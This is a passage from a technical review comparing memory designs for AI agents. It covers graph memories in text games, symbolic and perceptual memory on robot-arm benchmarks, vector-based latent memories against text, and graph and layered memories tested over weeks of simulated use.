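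The results also show why storing both triples and text helps. The stored text mattered most in the cooking game, where the agent has to recall a recipe in detail. The stored text and the full history were both less useful in a game about returning misplaced objects, where the main difficulty is ignoring old locations.

A program also uses the graph to list unexplored exits and find routes, so the agent can travel to a distant room with one command. As with the graph agents in RoomKG, some of the lead may come from this programmed search rather than from memory. The scores average the best three of five runs, so they don't show how often each agent failed.

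The agent with AriGraph outscored GATA at all four difficulty levels of the cooking games used to test GATA. GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than GATA's small networks, but this can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4 with a full history solved only the first two levels.

In the dungeon game NetHack, AriGraph partly made up for a restricted view. An agent that saw only its current room scored 342 on average without AriGraph and 593 with it. An agent that saw everything explored so far on the level scored 675. Each average comes from three runs, with standard deviations between 109 and 203, so the difference between 593 and 675 may be due to chance.

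These results do not show how accurate the graph was. Anokhin and colleagues did not measure its quality because the model can express the same fact with different words or links, and a fact missing from the true graph may still be useful. They did report that the graph grew more slowly when a better language model built it. The agent did well despite any errors in the graph, perhaps because it could fall back on the original text.

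Newer results on TextWorld favour quite different designs. *MemPlan* (2026) describes an agent that turns its memories into rules and costs for a planning program, so that later plans exclude assumptions the game has contradicted. The agent scored higher than AriGraph and the other memories it was compared with, but on only seven games. This suggests that a stored fact can be more useful as a constraint on a planner than as extra text for a language model.

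*Memorilla* (2026) trains a compact latent memory, made of vectors, for a small language model whose own weights stay fixed. Averaged over three attempts, the model completed 24.2% of games with this memory and 18.6% with the full history as text. It completed only 15.3% with the vector memory before training, so the benefit came from training. With the trained memory, the agent got stuck less often in loops between rooms it had already explored. Most of the remaining failures were in the longest games. The experiment did not test a graph memory.

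### Sixteen tasks for a robot arm

Robots have to build memory from camera images, where much of what matters is hard to put into words. Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMME*, compared three kinds of memory on the same robot model, π0.5, which turns images and a written instruction into arm movements. Without added memory, it acts only on what the cameras currently show. The benchmark simulates an arm at a table and has 16 tasks in four groups:

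| Group | The four tasks |
|---|---|
| Counting | Move a cube a set number of times; put a set number of cubes in a bin as they appear; swing a cube back and forth a set number of times; press a button exactly when a moving cube reaches its target for, say, the third time |
| Permanence | Uncover a cube of a given colour after seeing all the cubes covered, either in a video or while pressing a button; do each of these after the covers have swapped places |
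| Reference | Pick up cubes that were briefly highlighted; pick up the cube that a video showed being moved; put a cube on the target used just before or after a button press; put it on, say, the second target used |
| Imitation | Move a cube in the way shown (carrying, pushing or hooking it); insert a peg by the same end and from the same side; retrace a pattern of straight lines; retrace a route around sticks |

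Symbolic memory in these experiments is a growing list of written subgoals. A separate vision-language model takes the current image and the earlier subgoals, writes the next subgoal and passes it to π0.5. Simple subgoals are instructions such as "pick up the green cube". Grounded subgoals add the object's coordinates in the image. Dai and colleagues also tested subgoals from the simulator, an oracle that always gives the correct next step.

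Perceptual memory keeps visual features from past images. One version samples frames evenly from the whole history, and another drops image patches that have barely changed. Recurrent memory compresses the history into a fixed-size state. All the perceptual and recurrent versions had a budget of 512 tokens, the same number π0.5 uses for its current images.

These neural memories connect to π0.5 in one of three ways. The first adds the memory to the model's ordinary input. The second gives the memory a separate network, which the part of the model that produces movements can read from. The third, called a modulator, uses the memory to rescale and shift the signals inside that part. Four kinds of neural memory, each connected in three ways, and two kinds of symbolic memory made 14 variants in total.

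The variants learned from 100 demonstrations of each task. The table shows success rates in per cent. The fine-tuned model that wrote the subgoals is Qwen3-VL-4B. MemER, an earlier hybrid system that Dai and colleagues rebuilt for the comparison, stores selected images and uses them to write grounded subgoals.

| Memory | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
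| None | 28.8 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 8.8 | 17.9 |
| Best recurrent version | 36.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 | 10.8 | 22.3 |
| Simple subgoals, fine-tuned model | 44.6 | 19.6 | 25.2 | 26.6 | 29.0 |
| Grounded subgoals, fine-tuned model | 38.0 | 39.3 | 31.6 | 21.9 | 32.7 |
| MemER (images and grounded subgoals) | 48.8 | 53.2 | 38.0 | 29.5 | 42.4 |
| Sampled frames with modulator | 65.2 | 25.1 | 36.3 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Simple subgoals, oracle | 82.6 | 21.6 | 32.3 | 61.9 | 49.6 |
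| Grounded subgoals, oracle | 83.9 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 64.0 | 84.1 |

People scored 90.5%, but they only had to choose the next high-level action, which a planner then carried out perfectly.

### Why each kind wins where it does

The robot model scored 84.1% when it followed correct grounded subgoals and 32.7% when it followed subgoals from the fine-tuned model. Both sets of subgoals use the same written format, so the 51-point difference comes from the fine-tuned model's mistakes. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which received instructions but no training on these tasks, did worse, at 11.6%.

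The oracle scores also show that a limited vocabulary lowers success. Correct simple subgoals reached only 49.6%, because "pick up the green cube" helps little when identical covers hide all the cubes. Adding coordinates raised success on the Permanence tasks from 21.6% to 93.3%. RoomKG's small set of relations imposes a similar limit.

But an oracle's subgoal specifies what the robot should do next, so it removes any mistakes in reasoning from memory to action as well as mistakes in the memory itself. The 51 points are therefore an upper limit on the performance lost to extraction errors, as the gap between predicted and true graphs was for GATA.

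Dai and colleagues conclude that symbolic memory excels at counting and perceptual memory at timing and imitating motion. The claim about counting holds for only two of the four counting tasks. With simple subgoals, the success rate was 78% at filling the bin, against 40% with sampled frames, and 95% at moving a cube repeatedly, against 87%. In both tasks, each completed action leaves a clear entry in the list of subgoals. In the other two, subgoals did worse than frames, with success rates of 5% against 92% at swinging a cube back and forth and less than 1% against 42% at stopping a moving cube.

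In the motion tasks, the robot did far better with sampled frames than with grounded subgoals from the fine-tuned model, both at retracing lines (54% against 7%) and at following curved routes around sticks (67% against 6%). With correct subgoals, it retraced lines 97% of the time, so words can describe that task well if the model chooses the right ones. On the curved routes, however, it succeeded only 56% of the time with correct subgoals, less than with frames, which suggests that language leaves out something the robot needs.

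Inserting a peg was hard for every version. Even with the oracle's grounded subgoals, only 16% of attempts succeeded. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the precise control the task requires, which memory can do little to improve.

MemER shows that keeping some of the original images can improve readable memory. It passes subgoals to the same robot model as the grounded version, but the model that writes them can also use selected earlier frames. MemER picked up briefly highlighted cubes in 71% of attempts, compared with 15% for the version whose subgoals were written from only the current image and earlier subgoals. It needs nearly five times as much computing time as π0.5 alone, compared with about three times as much for the grounded version.

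The recurrent versions performed barely better than the model with no memory. Dai and colleagues think adding shallow recurrent layers to a finished model made training unstable, so the result is weak evidence of what recurrent memory could do in a model built for it. Performance also depended heavily on how the memory connected to the rest of the model. With the same sampled frames, the model scored 44.5% when they passed through the modulator, 36.3% when they passed through a separate network and 30.7% when they were given as ordinary input.

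On a real robot, the best version with perceptual memory succeeded in 25 of 40 trials, the version with grounded subgoals in 19, and the model without memory in 4. Grounded subgoals did better at placing a set number of fruits (9 of 10 against 6), while perceptual memory did better at copying a drawing (8 of 10 against 2). The overall difference between the two types of memory is small for so few trials, but the pattern matches the simulation.

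### Keeping the whole video

*SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave a robot model the recent video itself, sampled at two frames per second for up to a minute. The video takes up about 5,600 of the 262,000 tokens that the underlying model can read. The model succeeded in 88.3% of RoboMME attempts, which is slightly below the human score but higher than any of the earlier robot systems. The closest was the earlier robot model given correct grounded subgoals, which scored slightly lower.

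Yin and colleagues argue that other memories suffer from "write-time commitment", meaning that their contents are fixed before anyone knows what a later decision will require. A symbolic store discards whatever its vocabulary cannot express, even with perfect perception. Because the oracle's subgoals reached only 84.1%, the team suggests that this commitment limits such memories more than inaccurate content does.

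The scores for written subgoals suggest the opposite, since accuracy seems to be much the larger problem for this kind of symbolic memory. Replacing the oracle with a real model lowers the score by 51 points. The oracle and the full video differ by only 4 points, though those two systems use different underlying models. On the Reference tasks, the oracle's subgoals scored higher than the full video, at 95.2% against 82.5%.

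Yin and colleagues also rebuilt three other kinds of memory on their own model. Retrieval scored 31.5%, compression 22.6% and a recurrent state 20.6%. But these versions were very small. Retrieval received eight evenly spaced frames, without their times or order, instead of frames chosen to suit the task. Compression had 64 tokens and the recurrent state had 16. The comparison shows how much these tight limits lower performance, but a fairer test of the argument would give each memory a similar number of tokens.

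Their edits to the stored video show that the robot uses it. When they masked one completed movement in a counting task, the robot's count fell by one. When they replaced a magenta cue with a red one, the robot reached for the red block. A person can also watch the video, so the memory is readable in that sense, though nobody has indexed it as facts.

The robot's written account of what it is doing is less informative than the model's internal vectors for the same words. At each decision, the model writes a sentence describing the current step, then passes both the sentence and the vectors to the part that controls movement. Changing the sentence to name a different target usually left the robot's choice unchanged, but swapping the vectors changed it. The vectors carry information from the video that the sentence may not mention.

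Using the full video also has a limit, since about 45 minutes would fill the model's input. The tests on RoboMME used at most one minute of video. A robot that works for days will still need to select what to keep or what to look at.

### Seven unrelated sessions

*RoboMME-Interference* (Rathi, 2026) tested what happens when the useful part of a robot's history is followed by unrelated experience. The benchmark uses the nine RoboMME tasks in which a video shows the robot what it needs to know. It places that video at the start of the history, followed by zero, one, three or seven sessions from unrelated tasks. Rathi ran the released RoboMME models without retraining them. The table shows success rates in per cent.

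| Memory | No history | 0 unrelated sessions | 1 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled frames with modulator | 18.2 | 45.3 | 38.4 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Image patches with modulator | 17.1 | 35.3 | 31.3 | 24.2 | 20.7 |
| Grounded subgoals | 20.7 | 34.2 | 32.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| Simple subgoals | 18.0 | 24.2 | 22.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| MemER | 18.2 | 32.2 | 27.8 | 22.9 | 21.3 |

The best perceptual memory lost nearly all of its benefit when unrelated sessions were added to the history. It samples 32 frames evenly from the whole history, and each unrelated session adds 32 frames to that history. If the useful video is about as long as one unrelated session, it supplies only about four of the 32 sampled frames once seven unrelated sessions have been added.

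The score with grounded subgoals fell less, from 34.2% to 26.0%, and ended highest. But it started with a smaller improvement over having no history, and about 60% of that improvement disappeared. Each rate comes from 450 episodes, so the margin of error is about four points. The lead over sampled frames at seven sessions is probably real, but the remaining advantage over no history is close to what chance could produce.

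The subgoal models wrote their instructions after seeing up to ten frames from the combined history, so the experiment also did not test the use of facts written down much earlier. A robot that had written a correct note straight after the video, such as "the red cube is under the left cover", might have coped better with the unrelated sessions.

A simple search recovered most of the lost performance. Rathi added a program that splits the history wherever the picture changes abruptly, finds the session containing the frame most like the robot's current view, and gives only that session to the perceptual memory. With seven unrelated sessions in the history, success rose from 19.3% to 44.7%, which shows that the model could still use the relevant video once the search had found it.

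The useful video was easy to find here, as Rathi points out. The current view resembles it, it is always somewhere in the history, and the sessions have clean breaks between them. The unrelated sessions also come from different tasks, so none of them shows a similar scene with a conflicting answer. The experiment took place entirely in simulation. It used one trained checkpoint of each model and one attempt per episode, so it can't show how much the results would vary with retraining or repeated attempts.

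### An index or a plain log

*eMEM* (Rasheed and Kabtoul, 2026) describes a memory in which vision models record what a robot sees as written descriptions, lists of objects and place names. Each entry includes its position, time and source. The memory groups entries into episodes, summarises them and links objects that appear together. A language model can search the memory by meaning, exact words, place or time.

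Rasheed and Kabtoul tested it with recorded tours of simulated houses, so every version of the memory received the same descriptions, including any mistakes in them. One simpler version could only search by meaning and filter by time. Another was a chronological log that favours recent entries and can look up the current surroundings. A third kept the full system but turned off matching by exact words. Another language model graded the answers, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

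| What the question tests | Questions | Full eMEM | Search by meaning | Chronological log | No word matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When in a series of tours an object appeared | 13 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 15.4 |
| Which source reported something | 22 | 83.0 | 61.4 | 62.5 | 47.7 |
| What is at the current position | 6 | 83.3 | 33.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Recalling a specific item from a partial cue | 30 | 90.0 | 66.7 | 71.7 | 85.0 |
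| Telling two similar houses apart | 53 | 67.9 | 60.9 | 51.4 | 66.5 |
| Rejecting a plausible object that was absent | 19 | 84.2 | 57.9 | 73.7 | 89.5 |
| Recalling one house after touring another | 54 | 70.4 | 57.4 | 70.4 | 64.8 |
| Recalling objects after a long delay | 36 | 97.2 | 86.1 | 83.3 | 97.2 |
| Average of the eight types | | 80.7 | 61.6 | 72.6 | 68.7 |

The log did better than the full system at placing objects in order, since an agent can read the order directly from a log. On 13 questions, its lead was about two correct answers. The structured index did better where the agent had to connect an observation with a particular house or source. Its overall lead of eight points is useful but not enormous, and the same people designed the system and the test.

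Without exact word matching, the score on questions about order fell from 69.2 to 15.4, because many descriptions of similar rooms have nearly the same meaning and the search could not pick out the right one. The system was slightly better at rejecting absent objects without it.

All four versions store readable text, so these results provide no evidence about latent memory. Some failures came from the wording of the entries. When a vision model had described a stool as "bar seating", a later question about the stool did not retrieve the entry. In another test, near-synonyms such as "keys" and "key chain" led the agent to report objects it had never seen.

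Merging entries can also introduce errors. By default, eMEM treats two objects as one if their names are similar enough and they are within five metres of each other, and it averages their positions. Two similar cups four metres apart could therefore be recorded as one cup halfway between them. AriGraph can return to the original text and MemER to its stored images, but eMEM keeps only descriptions, so it has no image to check against.

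## Language-model agents: memories stored as vectors compared with text

A language-model agent with a text memory must add the relevant entries to the model's input each time it needs them. Long entries fill the input and slow the model, while summaries save space by leaving out detail. Several designs from 2026 store the same facts as vectors, which shortens the input considerably. Developers report higher accuracy than text memories for most of these designs, but they usually trained the vector memory for the task and left the text memory untrained.

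### Tokens, weights and hidden states

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* divides agent memory into token-level, parametric and latent forms. A program can look up, change or delete token-level entries, such as sentences or triples, one at a time.

Parametric facts, stored in a model's own weights, take up no space in the input and add no computation at run time, but every new fact requires more training, which takes a lot of computation and can erase older facts. According to the survey, this form suits large bodies of domain knowledge better than details about one user. Adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to an unchanged model, are easier to add, remove or replace.

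Latent memory, in the survey's narrower sense, consists of vectors that a model computes as it runs. The simplest kind reuses them unchanged. For every token it reads, a Transformer computes vectors called keys and values, which it uses to attend to that token when processing later ones. An agent can save this "KV cache" and load it later instead of reading the text again. This loses no information, but the cache grows with the text and takes up a lot of memory. Other systems prune or merge the saved vectors, or train a module to write a smaller set of new ones. According to the survey, new vectors can lose or distort information, errors can build up over repeated reading and writing, and the extra module needs its own data and training.

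Memories stored as vectors are unreadable and hard to correct, and a different language model usually cannot use them because it has not learned what the numbers stand for.

### Fifteen vectors in place of 240 tokens

The most literal way to replace text with vectors is to compress a passage so that a model can later restore it word for word. *NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, using one adapter for encoding and another for decoding. The encoder reads the passage followed by a special marker, and its last hidden state becomes the first memory vector. It appends that vector to its input and runs again to produce the second, continuing until it has 15. The decoder then reconstructs the passage from these vectors alone.

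Training has two stages. The model first learns to copy a passage in its input. Then, over 15 steps, vectors replace the passage from the front, one for each block of 16 tokens, until 15 vectors stand in for 240 tokens. At step k, the decoder receives k vectors and the rest of the text, and has to restore the missing blocks. Only the encoder changes during the second stage, so it has to learn to produce vectors that the decoder can already use.

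How much this saves depends on what one measures. At about four characters per token, 240 tokens of English take up roughly 1 KB. Each vector in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, normally two bytes each, and Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested a version that rounds them to four bits. According to *Memorilla*, the model's KV cache needs 144 KiB (about 147 KB) for each token or vector in its input. That gives the following totals for one passage:

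| Form | Places in the input | Storage | KV cache while the model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 240 | 1 KB | 35.4 MB |
| 15 vectors, 16-bit numbers | 15 | 123 KB | 2.2 MB |
| 15 vectors, 4-bit numbers | 15 | 35 KB | 2.2 MB |

The vectors take up one-sixteenth as much of the model's input as the text does, which saves working memory and computation while the model is running, but they need between 36 and 128 times as much disk space. If the agent decodes them back into text before using them, it also loses the saving of 240 places in the input.

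The same vectors can serve as a search index, though not a very good one. On questions about long conversations, searching with averaged NextMem vectors placed a relevant passage in the top five results 44% of the time, compared with 80% for an embedding model, which turns text into vectors purely for searching.

### Letting the question shape the memory

NextMem gives every passage 15 vectors, regardless of the question. *ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to give more vectors to the memories that help with the question.

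Before any question arrives, a fixed copy of the language model reads each chunk of the agent's history. The memory stores the chunk's text and the hidden states at its last 20 tokens. The last of these hidden states also serves as the search key. When a question comes in, the answering model produces one extra token, whose meaning doesn't matter, and the hidden state after it becomes the search query. The program retrieves the chunks with the most similar keys, between 9 and 21 of them depending on the task. A small network compares these chunks and assigns each between 0 and 20 vectors. A second network, the projector, translates the chosen hidden states into the form that the answering model takes as input.

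All the trainable parts learn from whether the final answer is right. The model attempts each question four times, with random variation in the extra token, the number of vectors and the answer. Each attempt gets a reward r of 1 or 0, and its advantage is

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, so nobody has to label which memories were useful. In one example, the question was how meditation had helped someone study. The trained network gave few vectors to the closest matches, which were about group projects and studying with others, and more to lower-ranked chunks about stress, sleep and concentration.

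When Feng and colleagues raised the limit from 20 to 40 vectors per chunk, the success rate in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, fell from 52.9% to 48.2%. Capping the same trained model at 20 raised the rate to 51.1%, which suggests that the model had been using unnecessary vectors.

*Memorilla*, the latent memory mentioned earlier for its results on text games, does not select chunks at all. A fixed embedding model turns each document into a single vector of 2,560 numbers, or about 5 KB. For each question, the memory module starts with 16 learned vectors, or slots, and adjusts them using the question's vector. The slots then draw on every stored document in two rounds of attention:

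R ← R + attention(R, Z),

where R holds the slots and Z the document vectors. A small network processes the slots after each round. A final layer converts them to the size that the language model expects, and the model receives them just before the question. Only this module learns, and it has 194 million parameters.

The language model therefore receives 16 vectors however large the collection is. With 512 documents of 250 tokens each, it took 0.74 seconds to answer, compared with 19.9 seconds when it read all the text. The stored vectors come from a separate embedding model, so a different language model could use the same store. It would, however, need its own trained module. Deleting or replacing a document is easy because each one has its own vector, but changing one fact within a document means encoding the whole document again.

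### A graph that writes out its evidence

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval*, use vectors to search for facts but give the facts to the answering model as text. A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads a document in overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens and extracts up to 32 triples from each. The program merges duplicates and keeps at most 150 triples. It turns each one into a vector u, turns the question into a vector v, and scores every triple by

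s = vᵀ · W · u,

where W is a table of learned weights. It writes out the 30 triples with the highest scores, and a fixed language model answers from these and the question alone.

The small model first learns to extract triples that lead to correct answers when the answering model sees all of them. A second component then learns to choose 30 of them, and finally both train together. Each triple is either chosen or not, so the selection step provides no useful gradient for training. The program therefore uses the actual top 30 when it answers and a smooth approximation of that choice to calculate changes to the weights.

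Zhang, Yang and colleagues call the graph latent, but each vector belongs to a particular triple that the program can write out on demand, so a person could read all 150 triples. This makes it a hybrid memory, with symbolic content and a learned search. Because the memory's output is text, the answering model is also easy to change. The same memory components worked without further training with fixed models of 1.5, 3 and 8 billion parameters, from more than one model family.

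### How much of the gain comes from training

The table gives representative results for each design. LoCoMo has questions about long simulated conversations, FactKG has claims to judge as true or false, PersonaMem-v2 tests whether an assistant has picked up a user's preferences, and PubMedQA has research questions about medical abstracts. The last row gives the average result across three sets of reading questions.

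| Design and answering model | What the model receives | Test | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with text (%) | Compression of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NextMem, Qwen3-8B | 15 vectors per passage | LoCoMo | 28.7 | 69.9 | up to 16:1 |
| NextMem, Qwen3-8B | Text decoded from the vectors | LoCoMo | 54.1 | 69.9 | none |
| ElasticMem, Qwen2.5-7B | Up to 400 vectors | LoCoMo, ten choices | 84.1 | 68.2 | about 9:1 |
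| Memorilla, Qwen3-8B | 16 vectors | FactKG | 84.3 | 80.4 | 108:1 |
| Memorilla, Qwen3-8B | 16 vectors | PersonaMem-v2 | 44.6 | 27.9 | 1,974:1 |
| Memorilla, Qwen3-8B | 16 vectors | PubMedQA | 59.0 | 67.0 | 20:1 |
| Implicit graph, Qwen3-8B | 30 triples as text | Average of three | 63.3 | 54.7 | about 3.5:1 |

The text baselines differ among the four systems. For NextMem, the model read the original passages. For ElasticMem, a model trained by the same method read retrieved text. For the other two, an untrained model read the whole source. The ratio for ElasticMem compares its total input on LoCoMo with that of A-MEM, one of the two best untrained text systems in the experiment. The ratio for the graph is an estimate that assumes 13 tokens per triple, the average in the FactKG data.

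Text clearly outperformed vectors in the NextMem test, where neither version had been trained to answer questions. The test supplied the right passages in advance, so the vectors' lower score came from storing and using the passages, not from searching for them. An earlier system, ICAE, scored 54.1% when the model used its vectors directly. But ICAE had 128 vectors per passage, compared with NextMem's 15, and a different base model, so the comparison shows little about which method is better.

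Feng and colleagues provide the best evidence on training, because they also trained a text memory. On LoCoMo, ElasticMem scored 84.1%, while the untrained text systems reached at most 42%. A text memory trained with the same rewards as ElasticMem reached 65.0%, and one with larger adapters reached 68.2%. Training the text memory with larger adapters therefore reduced ElasticMem's 42-point lead by about 26 points.

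The remaining 16 points are harder to explain. The vectors come from the text, so they can't contain anything about the conversation that the text lacks. They may be easier for the model to use, or the learned search may find better chunks. Bypassing the extra token used for searching lowered the score by about four points, and removing the projector lowered it to 73.9%, less than six points above the best trained text memory. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the number of trainable parameters exactly, and that their controls do not isolate the effect of varying the number of vectors.

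A version of ElasticMem trained only on PersonaMem, a different set of questions, scored 72.6% on LoCoMo, higher than the text memory trained on LoCoMo itself. ElasticMem's advantage therefore does not come only from familiarity with this type of question. The LoCoMo test asks 314 questions, but they cover only two conversations.

On ALFWorld, ElasticMem completed 52.9% of tasks, compared with 44.9% for the best trained text memory. The comparison with untrained text systems is less fair on ALFWorld than on LoCoMo, because the vector memories received summaries of earlier successes written by Gemini, a much larger model, while the text systems built their memories from raw records.

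*Memorilla* does not compare its module with a trained text memory. The module was trained on more than three million general examples and then on the training questions of all eight benchmarks, while the model that read the text had no such training. Some of that model's text inputs were also longer than its normal limit of 32,768 tokens, which may have lowered its scores.

Replacing the module's document vectors with random noise shows how much of its score comes from training alone. On FactKG, a version of the module that ignored the question while reading the documents scored 78.7%, within two points of the larger model that read all the evidence as text. Its score hardly changed when noise replaced every document vector, so it was getting nothing from the documents. The standard module, with the same small language model, scored 82.6% and lost 5.9 points when noise replaced the documents.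 It therefore uses its memory, but most of its score on FactKG does not depend on that memory.

The memory seems to matter more on PersonaMem-v2. Three modules of almost equal size were trained the same way. The one that averaged groups of documents scored 31.1%, the one that took the 16 closest matches to the question scored 33.9%, and the one that used Memorilla's method scored 44.0%. Because the training was the same, this is good evidence for letting the question guide how a module combines the documents. All three modules used vectors, so the result does not show that vectors are better than text.

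Text kept an advantage where exact details mattered. On NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts, Memorilla answered "why" and "how" questions better than a search that returned 50 passages, but did worse on "who" and "which" questions. PubMedQA's abstracts average only 324 tokens, so there was little to gain from compressing them, and Memorilla lost eight points.

The graph memory was trained on 20,800 questions from other datasets, and again the text comparisons had no matching training. Some of the baseline scores also look odd. On one set of questions, an eight-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 29.3% when it read retrieved passages and 72.6% when it read everything. Yet retrieval was slightly ahead on a second measure, which counts words shared with the correct answer. The accuracy measure may therefore penalise differences in wording. On the word-overlap measure,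 reading everything beat the graph memory on average, 52.6% to 49.7%.

The test documents were also short for a study of long memory, averaging 1,356 tokens. At that length, the extraction limits allow at most 64 triples, so choosing 30 often meant keeping about half of the graph. A version without vectors did worse than the full design, which suggests that the learned search helped. But the results can't separate the benefit of the graph from the benefit of training.

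### What an inspector learns from reconstructed text

NextMem's decoder seems to make a latent memory readable by converting it back to text. The decoded text had a word-overlap score with the original of 96% on LoCoMo passages and 98% on short Wikipedia passages. At 96%, about eight words in a 200-word passage are wrong or missing, and those may be the important ones.

In an example from Zhang, Li and colleagues, the decoder recovered almost everything from a 91-word description of an invented woman called Alice. With a 190-word description, close to the length limit, it replaced Los Angeles with San Francisco, her electric violin with a bass, Japanese with Spanish and her cat with a rabbit. With 263 words, beyond the limit, it replaced a severe peanut allergy with "no dietary restrictions".

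These errors are hard to spot because the text remains fluent. An inspector who saw only the reconstruction would have no reason to doubt the rabbit. Damage to the vectors can also produce fluent errors. With moderate random noise, the decoder again moved Alice to San Francisco in an otherwise normal paragraph, and the writing became visibly garbled only with more noise. Comparing the reconstruction with the original would reveal the errors, but anyone who still has the original does not need the reconstruction.

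The decoded text may also differ from what the agent uses. In the NextMem test, the model answered 28.7% of questions correctly from the vectors and 54.1% from the decoded text, so the decoder evidently recovered facts that the model could not use directly from the vectors. An inspector reading the decoded text would therefore overestimate what an agent acting on the vectors could remember. Probes have the same weakness, and so did the written sentences of Yin and colleagues' robot model.

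The problem is smaller if the agent itself reads the reconstruction. An inspector then sees exactly the text that the answering model received, including any errors in the reconstruction. But the agent loses the shorter input that was the main reason for using vectors. The graph memory also lets an inspector read the model's input, and it needs less text because it writes out only 30 facts. In one example, the question was which of two documentaries came out first, and a reader could check that both release dates were among the retrieved facts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues did not test whether changing a fact changes the answer, so the model may sometimes rely on what it learned in training instead.

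Reconstruction therefore shows roughly what a set of vectors contains, but it is not a reliable record of what the agent saw or used. Keeping the source text is safer and takes little space, about 1 KB compared with 35 KB or more for NextMem vectors. ElasticMem already keeps its source text, so an inspector can read the chunks it retrieved and see how many vectors each received. This narrows down the possible sources of an answer, but a large share of the vectors does not prove that a chunk influenced the answer.

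## Language-model agents: text, graph and layered memories compared over long use

An agent that keeps its source text still has to find the right part of it months later. Many systems therefore have a language model reorganise conversations into notes, a graph or several layers before anyone asks a question. All these forms are readable, unlike the vector memories above, so comparing them shows what structure adds to plain text. Graphs have often been better at finding the right conversation. Whether they also lead to better answers depends on what the answering model reads, how long the history is and, when results are close, who marks the answers.

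### From conversation to notes, graphs and layers

Suppose a user mentions in March that Sarah lives in Leeds, and in May that she has moved to York for a hospital job. The simplest memory keeps both messages and indexes their words. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, scores a message by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight.

One keyword search can easily miss a message that uses different words, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, let the agent search up to four times and change its keywords as it goes. Their program, REFIND, also favours messages from sessions with several matches. It scores each message by

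1 / (60 + r₁) + 1 / (60 + r₂),

where r₁ is the message's own rank and r₂ is the rank of its session. The fourth-ranked message, if it comes from the best session, scores 0.0320, just ahead of a top-ranked message from the fifth-best session at 0.0318.

Other systems search notes instead. A language model writes a summary, a list of facts and some keywords for each session, and an embedding model turns them into vectors. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the "key" that the program searches from the "value" that it gives the answering model. A search might match the note "Sarah moved to York" and return either the note or the whole conversation it came from. The commercial system Mem0 stores single facts, and a language model decides whether to add each new fact or use it to change or delete an old one. If the new fact about York replaces "Sarah lives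 in Leeds", the agent can no longer say where she used to live. The notes can also be ordinary text files that the agent searches by word, as in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026).

Graph systems extract triples such as (sarah, lives_in, york). They often search these as AriGraph does, by finding triples that match the question and following their links. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that such a search can return a valid path over wrong links. Layered systems keep a detailed store and have a model write a shorter overview of it.

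### Writing the answers before the conversations

Most benchmarks generate conversations first and then extract the answers, which lets mistakes into the answer key. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) cites an audit that found such mistakes in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 questions. It sets the answers before generating the conversations.

Spencer's program first generates a fictional person's life as a list of facts. Each fact has the dates between which it is true, a label for how quickly such facts change, and a source, either chat or email. Amazon's Nova Pro model turns each event into a conversation or an email, and a checker tests whether the text contains every planted fact. The questions and answers come directly from the list. Finally, a model given the whole history answered 215 of the 220 questions correctly, and Spencer dropped the other five. The only evidence for those five was in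 emails from other people, which the model did not treat as fact.

One set of histories covers 14 users and 275 questions. The other follows six users for nine weeks, with 108 questions at the end of weeks 3, 6 and 9. Claude Haiku 4.5 answers every question three times and Claude Sonnet 5 marks the answers. The table shows the results for the short histories:

| Memory | What the answering model receives | Correct (%) |
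|---|---|---|
| None | The question alone | 15.2 |
| Recent events | The newest events, up to about 1,800 tokens | 73.0 |
| First hybrid | An overview that ordinary code compiles from the graph | 89.5 |
| Vector search | The stored records closest in meaning to the question | 91.0 |
| Graph | Facts linked to the names in the question, with their sources | 93.2 |
| Map | An overview of limited length that a language model maintains | 94.2 |
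| Second hybrid | An overview that a language model writes from the graph and dated events, plus the relevant part of the graph | 96.8 |
| Full history | Everything, in order | 97.9 |

The agent answered 799 of 825 questions correctly with the second hybrid and 808 with the full history, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.21). It did far worse with the recent-events window, which had the same average token budget as the hybrid, so selecting and organising the material clearly helped. But none of the memories scored higher than the full history.

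The first hybrid did worse than either the graph or the map. The graph contained no narrative for the code to use, and joining its pieces multiplied the extraction errors. Spencer designed the second hybrid after seeing the first fail on the same questions, and acknowledges that the second's 96.8% is partly a development score. The nine-week users are a fairer test because Spencer generated them after finalizing the design.

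### The tenure crossover

Over nine weeks, the order of the memories changed. The table shows the percentage of 324 answers that were correct at each point:

| Memory | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 81.2 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| Vector search | 75.3 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| Graph | 75.9 | 79.0 | 90.4 |
| Second hybrid | 80.2 | 85.8 | 93.2 |
| Full history | 82.4 | 85.8 | 88.9 |

The map led the graph by 17 answers at week 3 but trailed it by 39 at week 9. Spencer calls this reversal the tenure crossover, where tenure is how long the assistant has served its user. The graph gained an average of 17.3 points relative to the map. It gained for five of the six users and stayed level for the other, a result just short of significance with so few users (p = 0.063).

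Spencer attributes the crossover to eviction from the map, which has a fixed budget. On questions about the earliest events, the map's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, while the graph's rose from 94.4% to 100%. Vector search keeps every record, but its accuracy also fell, from 88.9% to 70.4%, because newer records on similar subjects crowd out the old ones.

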